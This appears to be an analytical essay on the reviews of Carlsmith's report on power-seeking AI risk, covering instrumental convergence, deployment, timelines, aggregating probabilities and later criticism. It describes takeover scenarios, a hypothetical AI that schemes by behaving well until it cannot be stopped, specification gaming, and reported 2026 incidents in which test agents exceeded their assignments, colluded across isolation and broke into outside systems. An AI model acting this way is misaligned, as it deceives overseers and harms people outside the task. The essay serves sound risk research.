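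Garfinkel was also unsure about how quickly humans might lose control to AI systems. They might lose it gradually, with different systems responsible in different years, or in a single disaster. He thought the difference probably mattered for judging whether people could correct course. Carlsmith said he would like to be clearer about this himself, and that he gave most weight to two scenarios. In one, some of the AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can resist them. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in many separate ways within a fairly short period, say under five years, without a coordinated rebellion. Carlsmith was more optimistic that people would notice a slower decline and cooperate to stop it.

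The five-year figure would have helped anyone estimating the probability of premise 5, because it indicates how long institutions would have to react. A reviewer who pictured a fifty-year decline had a good reason to give a lower probability than Carlsmith's.

He also admitted that one route fits his definition badly. People might hand over power through a series of voluntary trades that benefit both sides and end up in a world that most of them would have rejected on reflection. He called this an edge case that could still matter in practice.

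### Planning, strategic awareness and objectives

Garfinkel and Carlsmith eventually found that they had been using "planning" in two senses. They also had different reasons for thinking that planning makes an AI system more dangerous.

Garfinkel argued that any behaviour a system can reach by planning, it could in principle reach by trial and error. A version of AlphaGo that couldn't plan would match the real one if it played enough games. He thought one danger of planning is that it can hide the trial and error. A system that had to learn murder by practice would give people many warning signs, while one that worked out the method in an unreadable internal simulation might give none. He compared the first system to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination by practice and would be told to stop long before he got good at it.

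Carlsmith cared about planning because a system that chooses actions by predicting their effects can identify power as useful, even if nobody rewarded it for seeking power. He also doubted that trial and error could replace planning for every task. His example was having to work out, within a time limit, how to build a car from unfamiliar materials on a new planet.

These two reasons call for somewhat different precautions. If Garfinkel is right, planning is most dangerous where developers can't inspect it, and making the simulations readable would remove much of the danger. Carlsmith's reason also applies to readable planners, although developers would have a better chance of catching them.

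Soares thought many more systems would count as planners than Carlsmith did. Suppose engineers want to build a tiny factory out of proteins, and train a model to predict where the atoms in a protein will be. The training rewards accuracy averaged over all the atoms, so the model mostly learns about atoms in the middle of an enzyme, but the engineers care about the few at the site where the reaction happens. Soares argued that any system that can produce a working design must concentrate on the questions that decide whether it works, and he would call that planning in pursuit of an objective.

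Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether this kind of planning would also lead a system to recognize that power is useful. He said that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it, though he admitted that he didn't know the squirrel science. He suggested that an AI system might design nanomachines in a similarly rigid way. Soares agreed that if such a method could save the world, it should immediately become the top priority, but he didn't expect it to be feasible.

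One reviewer wanted a stricter idea of planning and the other a looser one. Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to choosing actions with a model of the world that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans this way. The system need not plan all the time or have an explicit formula for its goals, and it may be hard to tell whether it is planning at all.

Carlsmith gave strategic awareness a similarly loose test. The system's model should let it predict outcomes such as the result of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and it must use that model when it plans. He wrote that this property comes in degrees, so readers must decide how much is enough. At least one later respondent, the superforecaster who answered the whole survey twice under two definitions, had trouble with this.

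Soares didn't think strategic awareness mattered very much. He thought an AI system that killed everyone would probably have it, but he put even odds on whether a system that people used to end the danger would have it. Carlsmith wasn't sure that they disagreed. He had designed the concept to pick out the systems to which the instrumental convergence argument applies, and he treated systems that people could use safely without strategic awareness as a separate matter.

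Garfinkel worried more about the term "objectives" than about the other two. He described a couch potato who spends most of the day at home playing video games. This person plans (by considering the gym and deciding to stay in) and understands what power is, but isn't what people picture when they read about a strategically aware planner. Garfinkel thought that talking about objectives makes harmless behaviour seem harder to produce than it is. If developers had to choose goals that happened to balance out as laziness, the task would be like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stayed still. He saw no sign that lazy people depend on such a delicate balance.

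Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding hassle, and will seek power if it takes little enough effort. Most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, for example. He thought the hard part was building something equally harmless that also outperformed the best humans at science or military strategy. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are like couch potatoes in other respects, and that it wasn't hard to imagine making them better at science without making them much hungrier for power. This is a substantial concession, although it only shows that great ability and modest ambitions can go together at roughly human level.

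Garfinkel also objected that the report uses "AI system" for two very different things, unified systems and networks of models. Building the International Space Station took thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software, and an automated version of that work might be a loose network of thousands of models. Institutional design would then be a better guide than human psychology, the danger might come from how the models interact, and keeping people involved at certain points would look more promising. He suggested that the report concentrate on unified systems and treat networks as a secondary case.

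Carlsmith called the point about interactions important and useful, because researchers usually imagine a single training procedure. He observed that Google is in some sense an agent, but that people who treated it as a very large human would often mispredict its behaviour. Still, he hesitated to leave networks out, because he didn't want people to conclude that a modular future would avoid all the problems he described. That is a reason to discuss networks somewhere in the report, but it doesn't show that one argument works equally well for networks and single systems.

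### From misaligned to power-seeking

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. He accepted the traditional claim that, for the great majority of possible goals, the best plan involves gaining power in harmful ways. But Carlsmith claimed that, among the systems people would actually build, an APS system with misaligned behaviour of any kind will very probably seek power in misaligned ways too. Garfinkel didn't see why this would follow.

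In the review form Open Philanthropy published, he describes a robot whose trainers don't want it to hurt people or walk through fire exits. They punish anything resembling violence, and the robot learns to rate violent plans very poorly. But the training building has only one fire exit, so the robot learns to avoid that particular door. In a new building it still doesn't hurt anyone, but it walks through fire exits, so it is misaligned without seeking power.

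Carlsmith thought this was a useful example. He suspected that goals to bring something about lead to power-seeking more readily than rules against doing something. His framing deliberately covered both, and he said the matter deserved "further clarity on my part". He also found it plausible that asking directly how likely a system is to seek power would be better than first asking whether its objectives are slightly wrong.

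Garfinkel then asked what makes power-seeking hard to train away. He imagined a toy car that can switch its engine on or leave it off, and can then change its speed several times. With made-up numbers, if it makes five further choices with three options each, there are 243 possible trips with the engine on and one with it off. With a hundred options each time, there are ten billion with the engine on. So nearly every goal that concerns the car's movements would favour starting the engine. But someone who wants the engine off can give negative feedback whenever the car starts it, and the extra options don't make that training any harder.

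Real systems are more complicated, and Garfinkel considered two reasons why that might matter. One is that training may not generalise. If every door a system is trained to avoid has "EXIT" painted in green, it may still walk through doors marked in red. He thought a system punished for every form of coercion would have to generalise far worse than that before it tried to conquer the world. Only a tiny share of possible behaviours amounts to competent world conquest, so random errors in training would be unlikely to produce it.

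The other reason is that people may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, human judges rewarded an AI system that only appeared to be grasping an object. But a harmless personal assistant is very different from a system that succeeds in conquering the world. To get from one to the other, a system would pass through clumsy attempts at conquest, smaller acts of violence and skills that an assistant never needs. Garfinkel thought people would have to misjudge these steps very badly, over a long period, to keep rewarding the system as it moved toward conquest.

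Carlsmith answered that he wasn't mainly worried about people rewarding behaviour that looked bad. He described a system trained to do science that acquires a goal such as learning as much science as possible. Once it can plan and understands its situation, it works out that killing people now would get it stopped, and that behaving well until nobody can stop it would serve the goal better. People then reward its good behaviour and unknowingly strengthen the scheming behind it. The system never shows them the clumsy intermediate stages.

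This directly answers Garfinkel's point about distance, but it requires the system to acquire the dangerous goal early, its incentives to favour waiting, and the developers to miss the deception. Carlsmith raised these doubts himself and called the scenario a "pretty specific kind of story". He wrote that he would feel much better if he knew such deception would never occur. In the report, he had treated the specificity of this behaviour as a reason for some optimism, since developers would be looking for it. If Garfinkel is right about the other routes, much of premise 3 depends on this one, and Carlsmith's 40% for the premise may be too high.

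Carlsmith also drew on human history, arguing that humans seek power much as instrumental convergence predicts. Garfinkel thought this was weak evidence, since evolution often rewarded violence. He recalled high-end estimates that people who passed on their genes may have committed about 0.25 murders each on average. Developers would practically never reward an AI system for murder, and they could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. Even so, most people find some violent acts unthinkable, whatever they stand to gain, and Garfinkel found it easy to imagine training an AI system to react the same way to most ways of seizing power.

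Carlsmith agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism, but he had two reservations. A system trained never to kill might do something nearly as bad that its training didn't cover, such as freezing people cryonically. Developers also want AI systems to seek some kinds of power, for instance by learning useful information, so they can't simply train an aversion to anything that resembles power-seeking.

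Carlsmith had argued that making a technology work is generally easier than making it work safely, as with planes. In his review, Garfinkel accepted this in principle but pointed out that some failures are much less natural than others. Someone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers ends in an explosion. He thought it an open question whether a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone is more like a plane that is very unlikely to crash or a pair of trousers that is very unlikely to explode. Carlsmith liked the example and agreed that if power-seeking isn't a natural failure for APS systems, "things are really looking up".

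Thorstad's later working paper examines power-seeking theorems, but a theorem about most possible goals wouldn't answer Garfinkel's objection that developers don't pick goals at random.

### Systems deployed by accident or in spite of warnings

Soares, who was more pessimistic than the report, objected to Premise 3, which concerns dangerous systems that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". He thought systems wouldn't need to look good to be deployed. In one of his examples, a developer finds its AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this removes only the visible signs. In another, a government already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly, so the developer decides that releasing its own system is less risky.

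Carlsmith found the second example "pretty imaginable". He doubted the first, because he expected the heads of AI companies to react much more strongly if they saw such plans. He agreed that he and the reviewer probably differed about how competent the world is, but argued that incompetence sometimes helps. People are suspicious of strange new technology, and small accidents can provoke a strong backlash, as they have with nuclear power and self-driving cars.

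Garfinkel, by contrast, said that this part of the report, on why people might use systems they know to be misaligned, changed his mind more than any other. An analogy with genetically engineered chimpanzees helped to persuade him. Carlsmith therefore didn't neglect the subject of Soares's complaint, but he worded premise 3 more narrowly than the discussion behind it.

Soares was also more pessimistic about timing. He expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the short interval between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody releasing one, though he didn't expect it to be harder than every other technical problem in history. Hoping otherwise sounded to him like hoping one's code won't have bugs.

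Carlsmith expected to have years to work with systems advanced enough to provide useful evidence about the problem. He warned against imagining a "big red deploy button" that someone presses once with no idea what will happen. Developers release systems to limited groups, see what goes wrong and withdraw them, and he expected armies and businesses to adopt new systems slowly for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. Any particular release could still be fatal, but he thought people would know more by then than Soares's picture suggests.

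Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether a disaster short of catastrophe would make people more careful. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He argued that a ban on risky AI research would face much richer opponents. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but offered the reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone regained control. He could readily picture research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres.

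Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because he thought AI systems would pass too quickly from such damage to being able to finish the job. This shifted the argument from how governments would respond to how suddenly AI improves. To illustrate a sudden rise in ability, Soares said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found that comparison more convincing than Soares's claim that an almost correct design for a nanomachine is of little use, since early aeroplanes were very bad and got better gradually. A reader of the exchange suggested that the six-year-old could spend 200,000 hours growing up and training, leaving 800,000 for software.

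### Securing a good outcome, and understanding goals

Lifland, whose review came a year later, objected to the framing of the whole breakdown. Carlsmith had asked how AI systems might take over, while Lifland wanted to ask what lasting safety would look like and how the world could get there. The difference matters when there are many developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Carlsmith had taken the number of developers into account, but a reader who pictures one laboratory with one system may overlook the others.

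Carlsmith thought that estimating the odds of a good future was too broad a task, since people could also misuse aligned systems or face dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that safety depends on reaching a point where nobody releases a dangerous system, and that he could have emphasized this more. Lifland replied that one could ask what that stable point requires without asking whether the future would be ideal, which seems to answer Carlsmith's objection.

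Wallace suspected that people would learn how APS systems' goals work while learning to build them, which bears on premises 1 and 3 together. If he was right, people would be unlikely to know how to build these systems but have little idea how to align them, which is the situation Carlsmith worries about.

Garfinkel suggested that developers might assemble an advanced system from many parts. Carlsmith replied that if developers need machine learning for basic mental tasks because they can't program them by hand, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside parts they don't understand, so they can get the ability without the understanding. He allowed that they might build the planner out of limited parts, which would be closer to what Wallace expected. Machine learning has since produced very capable systems whose inner workings researchers understand poorly, which counts somewhat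 against Wallace, though his claim was about systems with goals of their own.

### What changed in the text

Open Philanthropy had hoped to use the reviews to improve the next version of the report, and a revision also came up in Soares's exchange with Carlsmith. Carlsmith posted the report on arXiv in June 2022, about six months after the main collection of reviews came out. The arXiv version is still dated April 2021, and its introduction, definitions and discussion of timelines are essentially the same as in the Google document.

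The comparison isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith has edited the Google document since 2021. It now includes a note from May 2022 and a link to the arXiv version, so he may have made other changes to both. But the review form contains some of the wording that went to reviewers in the summer of 2021, and its definition of the three properties of an APS system matches the arXiv version word for word.

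| Objection | Carlsmith's reply | Text on arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel: a shorter definition of an APS system would be better | Declined, with reasons | Same three-part definition |
| Garfinkel: the account of planning needs more explanation | Explained his own sense and why it matters | Same definition |
| Garfinkel: treat networks of many models separately | Accepted much of the point but hesitated to leave them out | Still counts many interacting systems as one |
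| Garfinkel: "permanent disempowerment" is unclear | Named his main scenarios and said he would like to be clearer | Same wording in premise 5 |
| Soares: people will deploy systems that look bad | Agreed in part | Premise 3 still requires superficial attractiveness |
| Soares: timelines are too long | Hoped to work out his own view later | Still 65%, with forecasts from April 2021 |
| Soares: the overall estimate is much too low | Said he was thinking about revising premise 5 | Still about 5%, with a note giving a higher figure |

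The changes are small. The arXiv version has an abstract, which the Google document lacks, and the note about the new estimate appears in both the abstract and the introduction.

Carlsmith had good reasons for declining some of the reviewers' suggestions, so the lack of change doesn't mean he ignored the reviews. But he also accepted that some points needed clearer treatment, and his replies to Garfinkel explain what he means by planning more fully than the arXiv definition does. When he rewrote the argument for the 2025 book, he was producing a new version and could start from a different structure.

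Timelines are the clearest example of something Carlsmith left undone. He told Soares that he hoped to work out his own view while revising the report or some time after, but the arXiv version still relies on other people's forecasts. These include Metaculus figures that he describes as correct in mid-April 2021, more than a year before he posted that version.

### From 5% to more than 10%

The May 2022 note is the only substantial correction to the estimate. In it, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had "gone up" since he made the report public in April 2021 and was now above 10%. He gave no reason and didn't mention the reviews. The note has no new credences for the six premises, so it doesn't show which of them he had come to find more likely.

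The author's original credences in the six premises multiply to 5.1%. Certainty about premise 1, that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, would have raised the total only to 7.9%, as would certainty about premise 4. Certainty about premise 2 would have raised it to 6.4%, and certainty about premise 6 to only 5.4%. Only alignment difficulty or disempowerment could have taken the total past 10% by itself, and its credence would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%.

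He could also have reached 10% with smaller changes to several premises, raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% and leaving the last at 95%. Each increase is between six and eleven points, well within the differences among the reviewers. In 2021 he had written that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so the new figure is outside even that range.

The reviews could be part of the explanation. His replies to Soares about premise 5 and common causes both pointed towards a higher total. But he said he had already been considering the change to premise 5 "for a bit", so Soares may have encouraged him without giving him the idea.

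The points he conceded to Garfinkel were reasons to think that power-seeking may be easier to avoid, so they would have lowered the total, if anything. Most of the other reviewers whose figures he published that December were also below 5%, so he can't have arrived at 10% by moving towards the typical reviewer. Either he gave more weight to the pessimists' arguments, or something outside the reviews influenced him, possibly the considerable changes in AI during those thirteen months.

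## Faults the reviews missed

Readers kept criticising the report after Carlsmith published the main collection of reviews. A careful reviewer could have raised some of their objections in 2021. Others depend on what AI systems did later, so the reviewers can hardly be blamed for missing them.

### Six numbers without their uncertainty

In autumn 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people built AGI, and said an argument for 3% would count as a major change. Bates argued for about half the lower figure in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. He came from health economics, where analysts routinely study how uncertain their inputs are. He thought people who multiplied six best guesses were hiding how unsure they were about each.

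He took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected aliens when plausible guesses imply many civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but finding no aliens shouldn't surprise anyone, because there is an even chance that none exist.

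Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. He adapted Carlsmith's premises, dropping the one about timelines and adding one to exclude catastrophes that people order an AI system to cause. His model took one answer to each of the six questions, possibly from different respondents, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates summarised them as 1.6%, although multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%.

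As with Carlsmith's reviewers, one low answer was enough to make the product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that, even if it is 100%.

The replies beneath the essay focused on the 1.6%. Bates had summarised the 5,000 products with the geometric mean of their odds, which is often a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation pointed out that the right guide to a bet is the ordinary average, which was 9.65%. He imagined a game in which the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A player's overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and a player who relied on it would refuse the bet.

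Another commenter noticed that the simulation wasn't needed to find the ordinary average. When a program draws each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages:

E[X₁ × X₂ × … × X₆] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[X₆]

Bates tried this and got 9.74%, and he put the small difference down to missing survey answers. Uncertainty about each premise therefore doesn't lower the average total. Much of the gap between 18.7% and 1.6% came from his use of the geometric mean of odds, which tends to push a figure away from 50%. It raised the separate answers, which were mostly high, and lowered the products, which were mostly low.

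Mixing different people's answers also breaks the links between each person's answers. Nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a usable figure for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures and averaging the nine results gives 11.2%. Averaging the answers to each premise first and then multiplying gives only 5.6%, which is what Bates's kind of mixing would give on average. The results differ because Kokotajlo and Lifland were pessimistic about nearly everything. Soares had warned about this when he asked for a common cause behind the premises.

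Outliers mattered too. When a commenter suggested removing the most extreme answers, Bates found that his 1.6% rose to about 7%.

He gave ground on which average to use but said that his main point was the spread. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses in your street, you want to know whether yours is one of them, not the average risk of fire. But a survey can't always show whether research could resolve the uncertainty. One respondent might think that a fair coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate, and another that alignment is either very easy or very hard. Both would write 50%, but only the second would expect research to change the figure much.

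A reviewer could have raised all of this in 2021, since the method was three years old. None of the main objections in Carlsmith's summary table concerns it, and the form called for a single figure per premise. Carlsmith's report gave a range of 1% to 40%, so he hadn't hidden his uncertainty, but he hadn't analysed it systematically. The omission makes it harder to see which premise is most worth investigating, though it doesn't make his 5% wrong. Bates thought the premise most worth investigating was whether people could contain a misaligned system.

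In a companion essay, he argued that people in the field check one another's numbers more than the structure of their models. In his example, the dates of dangerous AI and of a solution to alignment were both uncertain, so either could come first, and the estimated risk fell by about a third. His complaint would be a little unfair to Carlsmith's reviewers, because Soares and Garfinkel criticized the structure in 2021 and Lifland did so in 2022. But none of them proposed treating the date of a solution as a variable with its own probabilities.

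### Would an AI system want that much power?

Two of the reviewers, Thorstad and Tarsney, later wrote academic papers on instrumental convergence, the part of the report that Garfinkel had found least convincing. Judging by Carlsmith's table, neither had said much about it in 2021. Thorstad had wanted a more positive argument for it, and Tarsney's listed objections don't include it. Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures, and he thought that in some worlds where AI systems took over, people might have done better to give them power in the first place.

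Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity and amount to an existential catastrophe.

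Carlsmith's argument depends on the last of these, but most defences support only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

In Carlsmith's own example about money, hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. He takes this to show that people seek power when it is easy enough to get. The two examples are compatible, because crossing the street hurts nobody. They lead to different conclusions about AI systems because it is unclear whether such a system would see taking power from humanity as more like collecting a cheque or robbing a bank. That depends on how much the system cares about people, and no general fact about the usefulness of power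 can settle it.

Thorstad asks how badly misaligned a system would have to be for the argument to work. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires something much worse, such as a system that gives little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one that gives some other goal enough weight to override that concern. He grants that training often goes wrong. In one experiment, a program that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks such failures are much less likely in systems trained on text about nearly every subject, and that no known example is close to being as severe as the argument requires.

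Thorstad also tried a small test based on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can recognise the wrong, but it doesn't show much about what a more capable system would do. Thorstad remarks that a system bent on disempowering humanity would hardly announce it, so a harmless system and a scheming one would give the same answer.

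The other support for the argument is mathematical. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make the best strategies tend to seek power. Their proof concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Carlsmith thanks one of these colleagues, Rohin Shah, for early comments on the report.

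A toy case illustrates the result. Suppose an agent can either accept a shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states. In 18 of them, the best reward is in one of the three states the agent can reach only by staying on.

Thorstad's 2024 working paper raises five difficulties for theorems of this sort, and most of them are visible in the toy case. Staying switched on falls far short of conquering the world. Counting all 24 arrangements equally ignores the fact that designers don't assign rewards blindly. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown may find an easy technical fix. The agent has no moral understanding. The theorems use simple models of learning to represent a mind clever enough to defeat humanity, though psychologists consider such models inadequate even for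 human thought. Garfinkel had made the point about designers in 2021 with a toy car example.

The working paper also examines a theorem by another of Carlsmith's reviewers. In 2015 Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen modelled a superintelligent agent that distributes resources among the regions of the universe and tries to maximise the sum of its satisfaction with each:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If the agent doesn't care what happens in region 3, then u₃ stays the same whatever it does there. It loses nothing by stripping region 3 of resources, and it gains if it can use them elsewhere. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion that humans are in danger depends on assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region where they live. People who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about that assumption.

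In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants the pessimists more than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligent AI's desires amount to a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether any version of the instrumental convergence thesis would then be both true and strong enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. According to Thorstad, Gallow's results support only a few tendencies, such as keeping options open, protecting current goals and leaving less to chance.

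Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power and instrumental convergence within decision theory and concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth. But it may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose an agent can have either a fortune or a large, loyal following. The fortune is more useful for building a factory and the following for winning an election, so neither option simply gives more power.

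Reviewers filling in the form assessed Carlsmith's case, and if his defence of a premise was thin, they could say so and lower their probability for it. Thorstad set out exactly what the premise required and then looked for the best support anyone had offered for it, including work the report didn't depend on. That took much longer, and his working paper appeared three years after the reviews. His papers don't give his own probabilities, so a reader who finds him persuasive still has to decide how far to lower Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3.

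A forum reader accused the report of ignoring the costs and risks that an AI system would weigh before attempting a takeover, but withdrew the charge and apologised after Carlsmith quoted the passages that discuss them. Carlsmith still conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the report's weakest parts, and named Garfinkel's review among the places where people had challenged it.

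Carlsmith's diagnosis uses the distinction between full PS-alignment, which covers all inputs, and practical PS-alignment, which covers the inputs a system will actually receive. The report argued that a system that misbehaves on some inputs will probably seek power on some inputs. But the danger depends on the inputs it actually receives, and for those the report only lists reasons why power-seeking might be hard to prevent. Carlsmith now thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting power-seeking on those inputs from systems that couldn't take over easily, only a set of worries that grow as takeover gets easier. The reviews did catch this fault, but Carlsmith took several years to describe it this plainly.

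### The shortage of real examples

The main objections in Carlsmith's table do not include the report's lack of real cases of AI systems seeking power. There were few to cite. Two years later, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public example of misaligned power-seeking and called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive".

She found much better evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program drove in circles to hit them, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Real harm had also occurred. One system used in American healthcare estimated how ill patients were by predicting the cost of their care. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it rated them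 as healthier than white patients with fewer chronic illnesses.

Evidence for power-seeking was thinner. Larger language models were more likely to generate text expressing a desire for power, which is different from seeking it. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. Several said evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they worried. She interviewed no sceptics, and said she lacked the resources for a representative sample.

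In 2021 a reviewer could have objected that the report relied on reasoning and toy experiments, but couldn't have known whether better examples would appear. Some have appeared since. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of that OpenAI model in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

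Attacking computers to gain unintended access is close to Carlsmith's own example of misaligned power-seeking, so Hadshar's finding is now out of date. But Thorstad's objection holds, because these attacks are still far from an attempt to gain lasting control over people.

### Danger during testing

Soares and Lifland objected that people might deploy dangerous systems by accident or in spite of warnings. The commenter on Carlsmith's collection who tested software on his laptop thought the danger could begin before deployment. He deliberately made it easy for a program to gain full control of the laptop. The laptop held keys to several servers and was more powerful than the machine that would eventually run the finished software. He couldn't know whether a program was safe until he ran it, and by then it might be too late. Even if most laboratories used carefully isolated test machines, one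 careless person would be enough. He merged the last three premises, gave them a combined probability of about 95%, and estimated the overall probability at about 50%.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) describes similar failures at Anthropic.

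The commenter was right about where trouble could start, even without knowing about these events. The argument is easy to repair, since premise 4 could refer to systems that people run instead of systems they deploy. The effect on the probabilities is less clear. Carlsmith was reassured by the idea that developers would try systems out with limited groups and withdraw them if something went wrong, but testing now looks like a less reliable safeguard. On the other hand, people noticed the attack and responded. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Carlsmith had hoped for warning shots of roughly this kind, though a two-week pause is a modest response.

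### The low timeline estimates

Wallace gave a 10% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. With 44 years left and no exact criteria for the premise, none of these estimates has been proven wrong, but they look much too low after five years of progress.

Persuasion is one of Carlsmith's examples of advanced capability, the first of the three APS properties. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Planning is harder to measure, but agents now finish much longer jobs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion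 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Whether such systems have strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense is still open to dispute, and someone who accepts that they have the other two properties could reasonably doubt this one.

A reviewer might have foreseen some of this, since Kokotajlo made the case in the comments under Carlsmith's collection. He pointed out that developers had begun spending far more on computing power and that larger models were picking up abilities that smaller ones lacked. He answered the objection that people could always have said this by arguing that nobody was scaling up models in this way before about 2010. He put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at 50%. Carlsmith put it at about 20%, which was twice the chance Wallace gave for the next 50 years.

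Carlsmith's caution had a basis in the evidence of the time. He cited a recent paper on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, as a reason to doubt that size alone would be enough, because mathematics and logical reasoning were still difficult, though he added that other results were more encouraging. Later evidence counts against that doubt. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The other reviewers could have made Kokotajlo's argument in 2021, but they did not yet have this confirmation of it.

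Aschenbrenner has publicly changed his mind. After working at OpenAI, he wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". AGI and APS systems are different, but someone who finds AGI by 2027 that plausible can hardly still put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at only 25%. Carlsmith's table still shows the 2021 figures for all three reviewers.

If people build APS systems before the deadline, Wallace's 10% could still have been reasonable, since unlikely things happen. But that outcome is nine times as likely on Anonymous 1's estimate of 90%, so it would be evidence that Anonymous 1 judged this premise better. Certainty about premise 1 would raise the product of Wallace's premise probabilities from 1.7% to 17%, but Aschenbrenner's only from 0.5% to 2.1% and Garfinkel's from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Those two also doubted several later premises, so they would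 remain below Carlsmith's original 5%.

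## What experiments on journal peer review show, and how the two procedures compare

Carlsmith's thirteen reviewers missed some faults that other readers found later. No journal refereed the 2021 report, so nobody knows what the usual two or three referees would have caught. But medical journals have run experiments on their referees since the 1990s, often by sending them papers with deliberate mistakes, and the results give some idea of what referees tend to catch.

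### How many mistakes referees find

In a trial reported in 1998, editors at the BMJ, a British medical journal, added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted for publication. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and got back 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The editors had split the reviewers into five groups. Some knew who the authors were and some didn't, some had to sign their reports, and one group didn't know that it was taking part in an experiment. None of these differences noticeably changed how many weaknesses the reviewers found.

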